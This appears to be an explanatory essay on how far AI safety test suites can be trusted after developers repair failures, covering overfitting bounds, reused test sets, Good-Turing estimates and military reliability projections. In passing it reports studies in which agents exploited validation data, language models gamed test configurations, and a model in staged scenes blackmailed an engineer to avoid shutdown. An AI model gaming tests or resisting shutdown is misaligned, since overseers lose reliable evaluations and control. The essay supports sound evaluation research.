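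Even with the short recipe, a clean pass on a suite of 300 items would support a limit of only 11.6%, which is worse than the 10% failure rate that the model started with. But the recipe has a decisive advantage over the thirty quotations, because it stays the same length as the suite grows, while the list of quoted failures gets longer. With the recipe, a long enough suite will therefore support the limit.

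The length of such a recipe is easy to understate. If the developer tried several amounts of training data and kept the one that did best on the suite, the amount belongs in the description. If people who had read the failures wrote the training stories, the stories may contain details that the seven words leave out. The starting model, like AlexNet, adds nothing to the length, but only if the suite had no influence on it. A model whose training data includes a published copy of the suite doesn't meet that condition.

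A developer could check a description by giving it to someone who has never seen the suite. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, did this with AI agents. One agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus, improved machine-learning models using scores on validation data. Another agent summarised its strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from the summary and the training data, without access to the validation data or the first agent's code. Across eight datasets, 32 tokens were largely enough. In one case, the first agent had made about thirty unusual choices in training a small language model, and its results could be reproduced from a summary of 16 tokens but not from one of 8.

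Bertran and colleagues also gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short summary. This test flagged every checkpoint that had exploited the validation data and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

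A safety team could use the same procedure, asking a second team to carry out the repair from a one-sentence description and running the suite on the result. The guarantee covers the model that the second team builds, so that is the one to release. The second team would also have to know nothing else about the suite, which is hard to ensure with language models because they may have read about well-known tests during training. It's also unclear whether safety repairs are as easy to summarise as the strategies in the experiment, which were mostly familiar settings and techniques. A safety repair often consists of new training examples, and much of its effect may depend on how they are written.

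### Information learned and information used

All of these counts are upper limits. A developer who has learned 1,000 bits could have built a model that passes the suite and fails elsewhere, but may not have done so. The ImageNet reuse studies found little overfitting after years of published scores, so actual overfitting can be far below the limit. Bertran and colleagues think this is because successful machine-learning strategies have short descriptions, even when finding them took a long search. Their experiment supports this explanation for ordinary model-building.

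*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) also provides evidence of the opposite. It examines search loops in which a language model keeps rewriting a program to improve its test results. Frontier models produced programs that exploited the particular test configurations, even though nobody had framed the task as an attack. So the danger that the transcript count guards against can occur without any intention to cheat. A large count is a reason to look for overfitting by other means, but it doesn't justify concluding that the repaired model is unsafe, let alone estimating its failure rate.

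A small count doesn't show that the model is safe in use, either. It only limits the gap between the model's results on the suite and its results on the source of the items. If that source leaves out the prompts that attackers will write, a developer could learn nothing from the suite and still release a model that fails badly. The figure of 69 items per bit also assumes that the items are independent. With Kaur's rough correction for prompts written from shared templates, it would rise to about 131.

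### Telling the developer less

If a test becomes less useful as the developer takes information from it, the developer can preserve it by learning less from it. Dwork and colleagues propose two methods, each of which puts a program between the developer and a protected set of items.

The simpler one is SparseValidate. The developer may ask any yes-or-no questions about the protected set, up to a fixed number, and the program stops answering after a fixed number of yeses. Suppose the question is always whether a new version passes every item. With up to 100 versions and at most three passes, 166,750 sequences of results could lead to a pass. That is about 17 bits, so 1,495 items are enough to keep the chance of any false pass below 5%. Without a limit on the number of passes, the count would be close to 2^100 and the suite would need about 7,200 items.

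The other method, Thresholdout, gives the developer a number. The developer can freely study a readable set of tests, while a second set is protected. When the developer requests a score for a version, the program compares that version's scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the readable score, so the developer learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the protected score with some random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget is gone, it returns no more scores. In the simulation with the meaningless attributes, this method kept the analyst from overfitting to the held-out examples.

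The method could help with item-specific repairs, because a model that passes every readable item but still fails 1% of protected ones has overfitted in the way Thresholdout is meant to detect. But that difference of one percentage point is well below the four-point threshold used in the simulation, which had 10,000 protected examples. For twenty questions, an accuracy of one point and a budget of one, the formal theorem requires more than 100 million items. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the constants in the proof for direct use, and far fewer items might be enough in practice. Still, the method seems better suited to measuring average accuracy than to detecting rare failures.

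*Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2024) shows that deliberate noise isn't necessary if each question uses a random part of the protected set and has only a few possible answers. Suppose the set has 10,000 items, and the program runs each version on a random 100 of them and reports only whether it passed. By Blanc's bound, twenty such reports reveal at most 0.8 nats, or a little over one bit, whereas counting the possible answers gives a limit of 20 bits. Because the bound is on mutual information, the protection against a false pass is weaker than the number suggests. The bound also grows with the number of possible answers, and the text of a failed prompt can take so many forms that the bound becomes useless.

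In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested restricted feedback on a loop in which a language model repeatedly tried to improve a program for classifying land by forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, the model proposed up to eight changes. The loop compared them with the current program on a reused evaluation set and told the model only which change, if any, it had adopted. Sun and colleagues set the threshold for adopting a change by dividing the permitted error among all the sequences of decisions that could have come before. Every change adopted with this method was a real improvement, whereas up to 20.7% of those adopted with other methods were not. The final program was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

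The standard of evidence becomes very strict as the loop goes on. By round 200, after five adopted changes and with an overall error level of 5%, a new change has to meet a significance level of about 5 × 10⁻²³. Real but small improvements will often fail to meet it.

The experiment also let the language model learn from a separate development set, and a safety team would need to do the same. That set had 20,000 examples, while the protected evaluation set had 2,000 or 10,000. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, agents told only whether each new model beat the previous best did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores, but they too had plenty of training data. Neither experiment shows that people can repair a model without seeing any of its failures.

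A safety team would therefore need two collections of items, one to read and one to protect. If a model fails 1% of the time, finding thirty failures to study takes about 3,000 readable items, on top of the protected suite. This may be practical when the items are short prompts, but less so when each is an elaborate staged scene. It is harder when a model passes every readable item and still fails the protected suite. The team then knows that something is wrong but not what, and the failed item may be its only example of the problem. Differential privacy, the mathematical guarantee behind Thresholdout, rules out revealing even a few bits about any single item. The team can read the failed item anyway, but then has to retire it and count that choice toward the transcript. Otherwise, it can write new items of the same kind and hope that they reproduce the failure.

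## The view that repairing a cause adds little selection

Suppose a calendar program crashes whenever a user enters 29 February. The programmer finds a line written as if every year had 365 days and corrects it. Thousands of other edits would also have stopped the crash, including one that handles that date as a special case, but the programmer never considered them. Most engineers would find it odd to count them as candidates. The programmer used the failed test to find the mistake in the code, and the mistake determined the repair.

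People who reason this way about AI models treat a failed safety test as a clue. The developer uses it to guess at a cause, checks the guess by experiment and chooses a repair that removes the cause. Even if the developer has read every failed prompt, hardly any of that text affects the repair, so the selection pressure should be small.

### How Anthropic describes its repairs

Kutasov and colleagues end by describing a process that they say has become standard at Anthropic. Researchers form a hypothesis about the root cause of a bad behaviour and test it experimentally, for example by training with and without a suspect environment. They then try solutions, looking for one that does well on a held-out test unlike the training data. Finally, they apply that solution to a large training run and check for the expected improvement and for side effects.

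Their example is a set of staged scenes in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, or commit a similar wrong. They began with three possible explanations for such behaviour. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, or training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect. The third possibility was that the safety training had a gap, because it consisted almost entirely of chat, whereas in the scenes the model acts on its own with software tools. In an unfamiliar setting, the model might then fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction, about how AIs behave.

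If the gap explanation is right, a model should behave worse when the scene gives the AI a name other than Claude, the character that safety training had shaped. The model did behave worse under another name, though it also behaved badly as Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Further reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, didn't undo the gains and even improved a model that had received no special treatment. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the gap was largely responsible for the misbehaviour.

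The evidence against the other two explanations is uneven. Reinforcement learning in that experiment used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training for other abilities had caused the problem.

Kutasov and colleagues also took a less direct path from cause to repair than the calendar programmer did. Knowing the cause narrowed their search, but they still tried many variants of the training data, which they call one of the most important parts of the work. They compared the variants by their scores on the staged scenes. They describe this test as held out because the best training data looked nothing like it, but they used its results to help choose among repairs, so it wasn't held out in the stricter sense.

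### Giving each repair a weight

A small change to the union bound makes the argument from causes exact. The ordinary version divides the permitted 5% error equally among the candidates, but the shares can differ. Before anyone runs the suite, the developer gives every possible repair a weight w, with the weights adding up to at most 1. After a repair of weight w, the model must pass enough items that a model at the 1% limit would do so with probability at most 0.05w. The total chance of a false pass after a repair is then at most 5%. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the Occam's razor bound.

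*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) explains that the best code for a set of weighted possibilities uses log₂(1/w) bits for a possibility of weight w. The repaired model must therefore pass as many items as it would have to after a transcript of that length. Each halving of the weight adds about 69 items.

Suppose that before the first run the developer lists eight equally plausible causes, such as role-play, foreign languages and very long conversations, and decides how to train against each. Every repair then has a weight of 1/8 and counts as 3 bits of selection. This adds about 207 clean passes, for a total of 505 after rounding.

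| Weight of the repair | Bits | Clean passes needed for a 1% limit | Limit supported by a clean pass on 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (only one repair possible) | 0 | 299 | 1.0% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 368 | 1.2% |
| 1/8 | 3 | 505 | 1.7% |
| 1/1,000 | 10 | 986 | 3.2% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 20 | 1,673 | 5.4% |

The last column follows closely from a formula in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023). If a model makes no errors on n examples, its true failure rate is at most (ln(1/w) + ln 20)/n, where w is the weight. With a weight of 1, this is the rule of three.

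The developer can try all eight repairs in turn, each on the original model, without needing more test items, because the 505 items already allow for any of the eight. The test will nearly always reveal a wrong diagnosis. For example, if the model fails 10% of the time because of role-play and the developer trains it on foreign languages instead, it will still fail about fifty of the 505 items.

The recipe for repairing the role-play weakness took 49 bits to write in English because the encoding had to distinguish it from every other phrase of that length. Three bits are enough to identify the same repair on a list of eight. Langford points out that any description language that marks where each description ends defines a set of weights, so counting the letters of a recipe and weighting a list of causes are versions of the same method.

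The vast number of possible repairs also need not matter, because repairs can be weighted. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) stresses that bounds of this kind depend on which hypotheses are likely, not on how many there are. The developer could give the eight causes half the weight and spread the other half over every other repair that can be described. Each of the eight would then take 4 bits to describe and require 574 clean passes in all. A repair that memorises thirty prompts would still be on the list, but describing it would take about 10,000 bits, so it would require a suite of about 690,000 items.

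The developer doesn't have to be right about which causes are likely. McAllester (2003) emphasises in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* that people can set the weights using whatever knowledge they have, and that the guarantee holds even if this knowledge is mistaken. A developer who gives the true cause a weight of one in a million needs more items, but the conclusion is just as sound.

A real repair involves more than one choice. Langford describes a way of counting them in which a learning algorithm logs its decisions, such as "second choice, third choice, first choice", and the log serves as the description of the result. A developer could keep the same kind of log. Picking one of eight causes, then one of four datasets, then one of three amounts of training gives 96 possible outcomes. Identifying one of them takes 6.6 bits, which brings the requirement to 753 items. The options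 at each step may depend on earlier choices, but the developer has to write the rules that generate them without looking at the suite.

### Causes that come to mind after the failures

Langford insists that the weights must be fixed before anyone sees the examples, but developers seldom meet this condition. They read the failures first and then think of role-play. Someone who then gives role-play a weight of 1/8 has used the suite to choose the weights, so the 3-bit figure is meaningless.

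Gelman and Loken (2013) show in *The garden of forking paths* why it is no defence for the developer to reply that there was only one explanation to consider. They discuss a researcher who analyses a dataset only once but would have analysed it differently if the data had been different. This researcher can truthfully deny having tried many analyses and reported the best. But a significance test assumes a fixed procedure, and the procedure includes what the researcher would have done with other data.

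One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study which reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. The researchers combined the two colours, but a difference in pink alone would also have fit their theory. They counted days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. A similar study in the same journal that year used days 7–14 and compared them only with days 17–25. Gelman and Loken don't accuse anyone of fishing for results. Each decision was reasonable and probably didn't feel like a decision to the people making it.

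The same thing can happen with three failed prompts. Suppose a developer might notice any of a hundred features in a prompt, such as a fictional setting or a claim to be a doctor, and each feature occurs independently in a fifth of the prompts. Even if none of these features is related to the failures, there is a 55% chance that all three prompts share at least one, which will then look like the cause. With thirty failures, the chance that they all share a feature by accident is about 10⁻¹⁹. Gelman and Loken similarly say that forking paths matter little when real differences are large and the measurements are good. The objection is therefore weak when a model fails often in one obvious way, but strong when a nearly safe model produces few failures to learn from.

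Even then, the added selection may be small. If a thousand different causes would each have seemed natural after some set of failures, the developer should count about 10 bits, or about 20 for a million causes. But nobody knows the number of such causes, and the person best placed to estimate it has already seen which one came up, and that may bias the estimate.

An explanation can also become so detailed that it only lists the failures. For example, "the model mishandles requests set on ships, in pharmacies and in letters from grandparents" sounds like a diagnosis but may describe only three prompts. Developers can also repair the same cause in many ways. Gelman and Loken observe that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. Similarly, "the model's safeguards are weaker in fiction" corresponds to many sets of training examples, some much closer to the failed prompts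 than others.

### Testing a diagnosis

The simplest precaution is to write down the suspected cause and the planned repair before training begins. This keeps the developer from adjusting the explanation to fit the next result, and it gives others something definite to count. It doesn't undo the influence of failures the developer has already read. Writing everything down before the suite runs would prevent that influence, but Gelman and Loken say preregistration hardly seems possible for most of their own research, because they could never have thought of their most important hypotheses without looking at the data. Safety teams have the same problem, since they run tests partly to discover failures nobody expected.

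A stronger check is to predict results on cases that nobody has run. Gelman and Loken recommend following an exploratory study with a second one whose methods are fixed in advance. They cite the psychologists Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large and statistically significant link between political attitudes and performance on a visual judgement task. Before publishing, the psychologists repeated the study on a large new sample, which they estimated gave them a better than 99% chance of confirming the effect if it was real. They found no significant effect the second time (p = 0.59).

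Suppose the model that fails 10% of the time fails only on role-play prompts, which make up a fifth of all prompts. It then fails on half of the role-play prompts. The developer can write fifty new role-play prompts and fifty plain versions of the same requests, and predict about 25 failures in the first group and none in the second. If role-play were irrelevant, each group would have about five. The developer has to run this test on the unrepaired model, because only that model still has the fault they are trying to explain. Running the same prompts on the repaired model shows whether the repair works on new wording. Neither run provides evidence about failures with other causes.

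Fifty role-play prompts are far too few to show whether role-play causes the failures of the model that fails 1% of the time. If role-play caused all of them, the model would fail on one role-play prompt in twenty, and the developer would have an 8% chance of seeing no failures in fifty prompts. If role-play were irrelevant, the developer would still have a 39% chance of seeing at least one failure. The developer would need several hundred prompts to tell these two cases apart.

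The most direct evidence comes from removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the failure still occurs. If a model trained with a suspect environment behaves badly and one trained without it behaves well, the environment contributes to the failure. A feature that three failed prompts share by coincidence would not pass this test. If the failure persists, the environment may still be a cause, because a second cause may be enough to produce the failure alone. A successful removal supports only removal as a repair, so a developer who wants to keep the environment and add corrective examples needs separate evidence that this works.

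This kind of experiment is better suited to testing a harmful ingredient than a missing one. Developers can only fill a gap in the safety training, and the material they add may help for other reasons, just as a painkiller can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of painkillers. It is unclear whether the stories about well-behaved AIs helped by filling a gap. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that showing characters with good psychological health helped, but they say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked equally well.

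### Why causes are harder to confirm in a trained network

The calendar programmer can put the faulty line back, run the program again and watch it crash. A neural network has no such line, because its behaviour depends on a huge number of weights that many kinds of training have adjusted together. Removing one influence means repeating some of that training. Two runs of the same training procedure can also turn out differently by chance, so a single comparison may mislead.

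OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example of how complicated the causes of a behaviour can be. Successive GPT models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI found that a user-selectable "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The reward used to train that personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

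The habit had also spread to answers given without the Nerdy instructions, which makes this case less like finding a faulty line of code. In those answers, it grew at nearly the same relative rate during training. According to OpenAI, the reward made answers with this habit more common, and later training used some of them as examples to imitate. The company retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in the model then in use. They rose again in the next model, GPT-5.5, which had never been released with the Nerdy personality. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause, and its training examples included many mentions of goblins.

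Anyone who tested the diagnosis by withdrawing the personality and waiting for the next model would have concluded that it was wrong. OpenAI's evidence that it was right is good but mostly indirect. It consists of comparisons of outputs, rewards and rates of mention, and doesn't include results from a model retrained without the reward. Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to trace, because a word search finds them all. A tendency to deceive has no telltale word, so a developer investigating it the same way would have to rely on a grader's judgement at each step.

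## The view that a failure used for repair no longer counts as a test

The strictest view extends the old machine learning rule against testing a model on its training data to cover repairs. On this view, a prompt becomes training data once a failure on it leads to a repair, whether the developer fine-tuned the model on it or only read it and wrote something similar. If the repaired model passes that prompt, the developer learns only that the repair worked on that prompt.

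People who hold this view see no use for an effective number of candidates. To calculate it, the developer would need the repaired model's true failure rate, which has to come from testing the model on new items, and a developer who knew that rate wouldn't need the number.

The items that the first version passed aren't new either. Suppose a model passes 297 of 300 items, and the developer makes three item-specific repairs. The repaired model will pass the same 297 again, which shows only that the repairs did no damage on those items.

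Old items are still worth running because later training can undo a repair. Mentions of goblins, for example, rose again in OpenAI's next model after the company had retired the personality behind them. The developer should expect the model to pass old items, so a failure on one is important.

Developers of safety-critical systems can't preserve their test items as valid tests by leaving failures unrepaired. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, note that customers and regulators commonly require developers to remove every known fault. Under that requirement, the developer must find and remove the fault behind any failure in operational testing, which uses cases chosen to resemble real use.

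### The cost of new items

Suppose the developer tests each of twenty successive versions on a new suite. Each version was built before anyone had seen the items in its suite, so it is a fixed candidate relative to that suite. To keep the total chance of a false pass below 5%, each suite needs 597 items, or 11,940 in total. Twenty models that were all finished before testing could share a single suite of 597.

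But sharing a suite takes few transcripts only if the developer learns very little from it. The table compares the two policies, using the transcript count for the reused suite. Where the developer reads failures, a colleague picks three in every round except the last. The developer retires those three and learns nothing else about the suite.

| Versions tested | What the developer learns from a reused suite | Items if one suite is reused | Items if every version gets a new suite |
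|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Only whether each version passed | 597 | 11,940 |
| 20 | Three failures in each round before the last | about 59,000 | 11,940 |
| 2 | Three failures in the first round | about 2,450 | 736 |

New suites need twenty times as many items in the first row, but only about a fifth as many in the second. They also let the developer read every failure in every round. The transcript count is an upper limit, so these figures may often understate how trustworthy a reused suite is. But a developer who wants both a guarantee and the freedom to read failures does better with new items.

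Hubis and colleagues use both policies in their system. Developers can read all of a validation set, while a separate test set stays encrypted and only its labelers can open it. The system shows developers a coarse signal of how far the two sets have drifted apart, and requests a replacement when either becomes unreliable. Hubis and colleagues found that this can require a tenth as many test examples as using a new test set for every version. The reduction depends on keeping the test set hidden, as in the first row of the table.

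The developer can use fewer test items by stopping each round at the first failure. The remaining items are still unused, so they can go into the next suite. A version that fails 2% of the time will fail after about fifty items on average. Nineteen such versions would use about 950 items, and the version that finally passes would use 597, for a total of about 1,550. But the developer would then have only one failure to learn from in each round.

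A developer needs many more new items to measure each version's failure rate than to wait for a clean pass. By the formula that Hubis and colleagues give for using a new test set every time, measuring twenty versions to within one percentage point takes about 670,000 items. When each item is an elaborate staged scene, even 1,550 may be too many.

### Estimating what the tests have missed

Failures found before the repair also help estimate the failure rate after it. If the developer completely removes every kind of failure the suite caught, the Good-Turing estimate of the remaining failure rate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests.

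In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, Good (1953) used a formula to estimate the chance that the next animal caught will belong to a new species. Good credits Turing with the formula and an intuitive argument for it. In safety testing, each test item corresponds to an animal and each kind of failure to a species. All acceptable responses together count as one very common species.

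To see why the formula works, take a kind of failure that occurs with frequency p. All n tests miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so on average it contributes

p(1 − p)^n

to the failure rate that remains after perfect repair of everything seen. The tests catch it exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives

p(1 − p)^(n−1),

which is almost the same. Adding up over all kinds gives the formula. For example, 300 tests have a 36.7% chance of missing a kind with a frequency of 1 in 300, and a 36.8% chance of catching it exactly once. A suite that catches many such kinds once has therefore probably missed about as many others.

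The two expressions differ slightly because one has n in the exponent and the other has n − 1. The statistician Herbert Robbins removed the difference by adding one more test. On average, the number of kinds seen once in n + 1 tests, divided by n + 1, exactly equals the chance of a new kind after n tests. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting in language models, sets out this identity. *Admissibility of Estimators of the Probability of Unobserved Outcomes* (Cohen and Sackrowitz, 1990) treats the two estimates as essentially the same. With 300 items and three kinds seen once, an extra test that the model passes changes the estimate from 1% to 0.997%.

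For the model with three failures of three different kinds, the estimate was 1%, no better than before the repairs. A model that fails twelve of the 300 items, four in each of three ways, has a much worse score, but its estimate is zero because no kind of failure appears exactly once. If the developer can really remove those three kinds, the model that started out worse will probably end up safer.

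Failures can remain even when the estimate is zero. Suppose the remaining failures are of very many kinds, each extremely rare, with a total frequency of u. The chance that 300 tests miss them all is (1 − u)^300, which falls below 5% once u reaches 1%. The twelve failures then support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate that perfect repairs would leave, the same limit that a clean pass on 300 new items would support. For the model with three different failures, the limit is about 2.6%, the same as before the repairs.

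Without an assumption about how the failures are spread, the guarantees are very weak. For 300 items, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general guarantee, taken from earlier work, that the estimate is within 30 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the typical error is about 4.5 points in the worst case. These figures cover every possible population, and a model that passes 99% of its tests is an easier case. But Good also warned that the formula works better when more species appear exactly once, and three is a small number.

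An estimate of the remaining failure rate can be right on average and still be high when the true rate is low, or low when it is high. Starr (1979), in *Linear Estimation of the Probability of Discovering a New Species*, showed that estimates made by extending the search, as Robbins did, may be strongly negatively correlated with the probability they are meant to predict. Suppose a model has four kinds of failure, each with a frequency of 0.25%. If the suite catches three of them once each and misses the fourth, the estimate is 1%, but only 0.25% would remain after perfect repair. If the suite misses all four, the estimate is zero, but the full 1% remains. Over many suites, the estimate and the true remaining rate both average about 0.47%. Newer estimators, such as the one in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), have a smaller average error than the Good-Turing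 estimate, but that error is at most a third of a percentage point here, and chance has a far larger effect.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend the same estimate for deciding when to release software. They call it an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average. In one of their simulations, with twenty equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true probability averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true probability in only 53% of the samples, so it would have been unreliable as a safety margin.

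### How defence engineers give credit for repairs

Engineers who develop weapons and vehicles face the same problem with fewer tests, since each test may destroy an expensive prototype. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes the American military's usual process, called "test, analyse and fix". Engineers test a system, trace its failures to their root causes and change the design. They then test again to check that the old kinds of failure are gone and no new ones have appeared.

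Another test takes time and money, so engineers also calculate how much the repairs should have improved reliability. The US Department of Defense handbook *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) distinguishes demonstrated reliability, which comes from test results, from projected reliability, which includes the expected effect of repairs.

The calculation first divides failure modes into those the engineers will repair and those they will leave, often because a repair would cost too much or isn't feasible. It then gives each repair a fix effectiveness factor, the share of the mode's failure probability that the repair removes. This factor resembles the reach of a repair, but it covers only one observed mode, while reach also includes kinds of failure that nobody has seen.

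*Discrete Reliability Projection* (Snyder, Fregeau and Spalding, 2014) works through an example from an air-to-ground missile programme. Eleven of 27 trials failed, so the demonstrated reliability was 16/27, or 59.3%. One failure mode accounted for four of the failures, another for two, and five modes for one each. The engineers estimated that the seven repairs were between 70% and 95% effective.

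The simplest estimate of a mode's probability is its observed rate, which is 1/27, or 3.7% per trial, for a mode seen once and zero for a mode never seen. Zero is certainly too low for the unseen modes taken together, because a complex missile has failure modes that 27 trials won't reveal. The method, which Snyder and colleagues take from a thesis by J. Brian Hall, therefore moves some of the probability from the observed modes to the unseen ones. It assumes 50 modes in all, whose average probability is 11/(50 × 27), or 0.81%. Each mode's new estimate is a weighted average of its own observed rate and the overall average. The weight on the mode's own rate depends on how unevenly the failures fall among the modes, and here it is 54%.

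The estimate for a failure mode seen once drops from 3.7% to 2.4%, and the estimate for the mode seen four times drops from 14.8% to 8.4%. Each of the 43 unseen modes gets 0.37%. The repairs then reduce the estimates for the observed modes. For example, a repair rated at 95% lowers the estimate for the most common mode from 8.4% to 0.42%. After the repairs, a missile has a 96.5% chance of avoiding all seven observed modes and an 85.1% chance of avoiding all 43 unseen ones. Multiplying these gives a projected reliability of 82.2%.

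The assumed total of 50 modes matters little so long as it is well above seven. With infinitely many, the projection is 81.6%. If there were only the seven observed modes, it would be 93.5%, because nothing would be left to discover. Varying the effectiveness factors has more effect:

| Effectiveness of every repair | Projected reliability |
|---|---|
| 0% (nothing repaired) | 66% |
| 50% | 75% |
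| The engineers' estimates (70–95%) | 82% |
| 100% | 85% |

The first row shows that part of the apparent gain from 59% to 82% didn't come from repairs. The method projects 66% even for an unrepaired missile because it allows several failure modes to affect the same missile, whereas the data assign one mode to each failed trial. The last row shows the most that perfect repairs could achieve. The remaining 15% of missiles would still fail from modes that never appeared in testing. The Good-Turing estimate of that share is 5/27, or 18.5%.

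Snyder and colleagues also applied an older method, designed for equipment that runs continuously. It gave a median projection of 74.5% or 76.9%, depending on how they estimated one of its parameters. The projection is therefore uncertain by several percentage points even if the engineers judged every repair correctly. Hall's method also needs at least one failure mode that occurred more than once, so it gives no answer for the model with three failures of three different kinds.

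In another example, engineers repaired a missile halfway through its tests. Before the repair, 8 of 11 trials succeeded, and afterwards 10 of 13 did. Assuming the repair worked perfectly, Snyder and colleagues calculated that the repaired design would have succeeded in 9.06 of the first 11 trials. They added this to the later results to get 19.06 successes in 24 trials, with an 80% confidence interval from 65% to 90%. On the strict view, only the 13 later trials count, and those alone gave an interval from 56% to 91%. The combined interval is narrower because Snyder and colleagues treated a projection as data and didn't account for the possibility that the repair worked less well than assumed.

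Experience with similar shortcuts supports that caution. The National Research Council mentions two methods, once used for certain missiles, that discounted earlier failures after a repair. In simulations, both made reliability look much too high, especially when the repairs had little effect.

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers also track how often new failure modes appear. In one of ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended Model Examples*, a system failed 42 times in 400 hours, or once every 9.5 hours. Ten failures came from causes the engineers had decided not to repair, and the other 32 came from 16 modes they would repair. With repairs that were 72% effective on average, the projected time between failures was 15.1 hours. Continuing to find and repair modes in the same way could raise it to at most 22.4 hours, because some causes would be left unrepaired and the repairs were imperfect.

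The model behind that projection gives an estimate of one new repairable mode every 33.5 hours at the end of the test. The Good-Turing method gives one every 67 hours, because six of the 16 modes had appeared exactly once. The model uses the times at which modes first appeared, three of which fell in the last 21 hours, while the Good-Turing method ignores timing. Both methods are reasonable, but their estimates differ by a factor of two on the same 42 failures.

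### Sorting a model's failures into kinds

Engineers can usually examine the part that broke in a missile, and software testers can often sort failures automatically. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the species method to fuzzing, which automatically runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs. The species can be the path an input takes through the code or the memory error it triggers, and a tool records either one.

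There is no comparable way to sort a language model's failures, and the estimate depends heavily on how someone sorts them. Twelve failures sorted into three groups of four give an estimate of zero, while sorting them into twelve separate kinds gives 4%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) had to make a similar choice when grouping other text. Grouping by shared words leaves paraphrases in separate groups, which increases the number of kinds seen once and makes the estimate too high. A group as broad as "answers harmful requests" would cover nearly every failure and wrongly reduce the estimate to zero.

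For this purpose, a kind should mean a set of failures that one repair would remove. The developer can test a proposed group of four failures by making the repair while looking at only one of the prompts, then checking whether the other three failures disappear. If they don't, the group was too broad or the repair was too narrow. The developer can't run this test on a kind seen only once, and those kinds determine the estimate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the method to deployed machine-learning systems, counts situations with too few examples as well as those with none.

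The way the tests were collected can also distort the count. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using public bug lists, which record most bugs once no matter how many people encountered them. A safety suite has the same problem if its makers removed similar prompts or wrote one prompt per topic. Nearly every kind of failure will then appear only once, even if the model makes the same mistake constantly in real use.

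Human attackers tend to cause the opposite error. Someone who finds a prompt that works will usually try variations on it, so kinds that would have appeared once appear many times and the estimate drops. Fuzzers that build on their earlier successes have this bias too. Böhme tested one such fuzzer on six programs and still found the estimates reasonably accurate, with the bias shrinking as testing went on. Those tests ran for 8.2 months in total and produced far more inputs than any safety suite contains.

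### Failures that appear only after the repair

The pattern of failures before a repair gives no information about failures that the repair creates. The missile calculations assume that repairs create none. Training a model to refuse requests inside stories, for example, might also make it worse at noticing a threat of suicide in a story. No count from the first test run would reveal this, but new test items would if they included such stories.

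A repair can also expose failures that were there all along. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a bug to a closed door, since users who run into it never reach the bugs behind it. They point out that these hidden bugs can't affect more people than the door stops. But their estimate applies to the software before the repair, and once the developer repairs a common bug, everyone it used to stop can reach the hidden ones. Suppose a staged scene ends as soon as the model leaks a password, which happens in 10% of scenes. After the repair, the model continues in those scenes and faces later choices that nobody has watched it make. Up to 10% of scenes could then end in a new kind of failure, even if the Good-Turing estimate before the repair was zero.

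### Judging how well a repair worked

Effectiveness factors usually come from engineering judgement, though some programmes can draw on records of past repairs. For a language model, a small difference in judgement can decide whether the developer releases it. The model with twelve failures in three kinds fails 4% of the time. If no unseen kinds remain and the repairs are 80% effective, it will fail 0.8% of the time, which is within the 1% limit. If they are 70% effective, it will fail 1.2% of the time and shouldn't be released. The developer who made the repairs is in a poor position to judge whether they are 70% or 80% effective. Passing the original tests doesn't help, because a repair can pass them all and still be wrong, as software patches can.

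Developers can replace the judgement with a measurement by testing the repaired model on new prompts of the same kinds. If the unrepaired model fails half of all role-play prompts and the repaired one fails 5 of 50 new ones, the repair is about 80% effective. With so few prompts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. More prompts would narrow the range, but the developer would then have to produce more new test items.

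### Who writes the new items

New items help only if they are new to both the model and the people who made the repair. A team that has spent weeks on role-play failures may write test prompts that resemble its own training examples. One precaution is to write all the items before the first run, assign them to suites at random and lock the later suites away. Hubis and colleagues likewise assume that the people who label the test set never discuss it with the developers.

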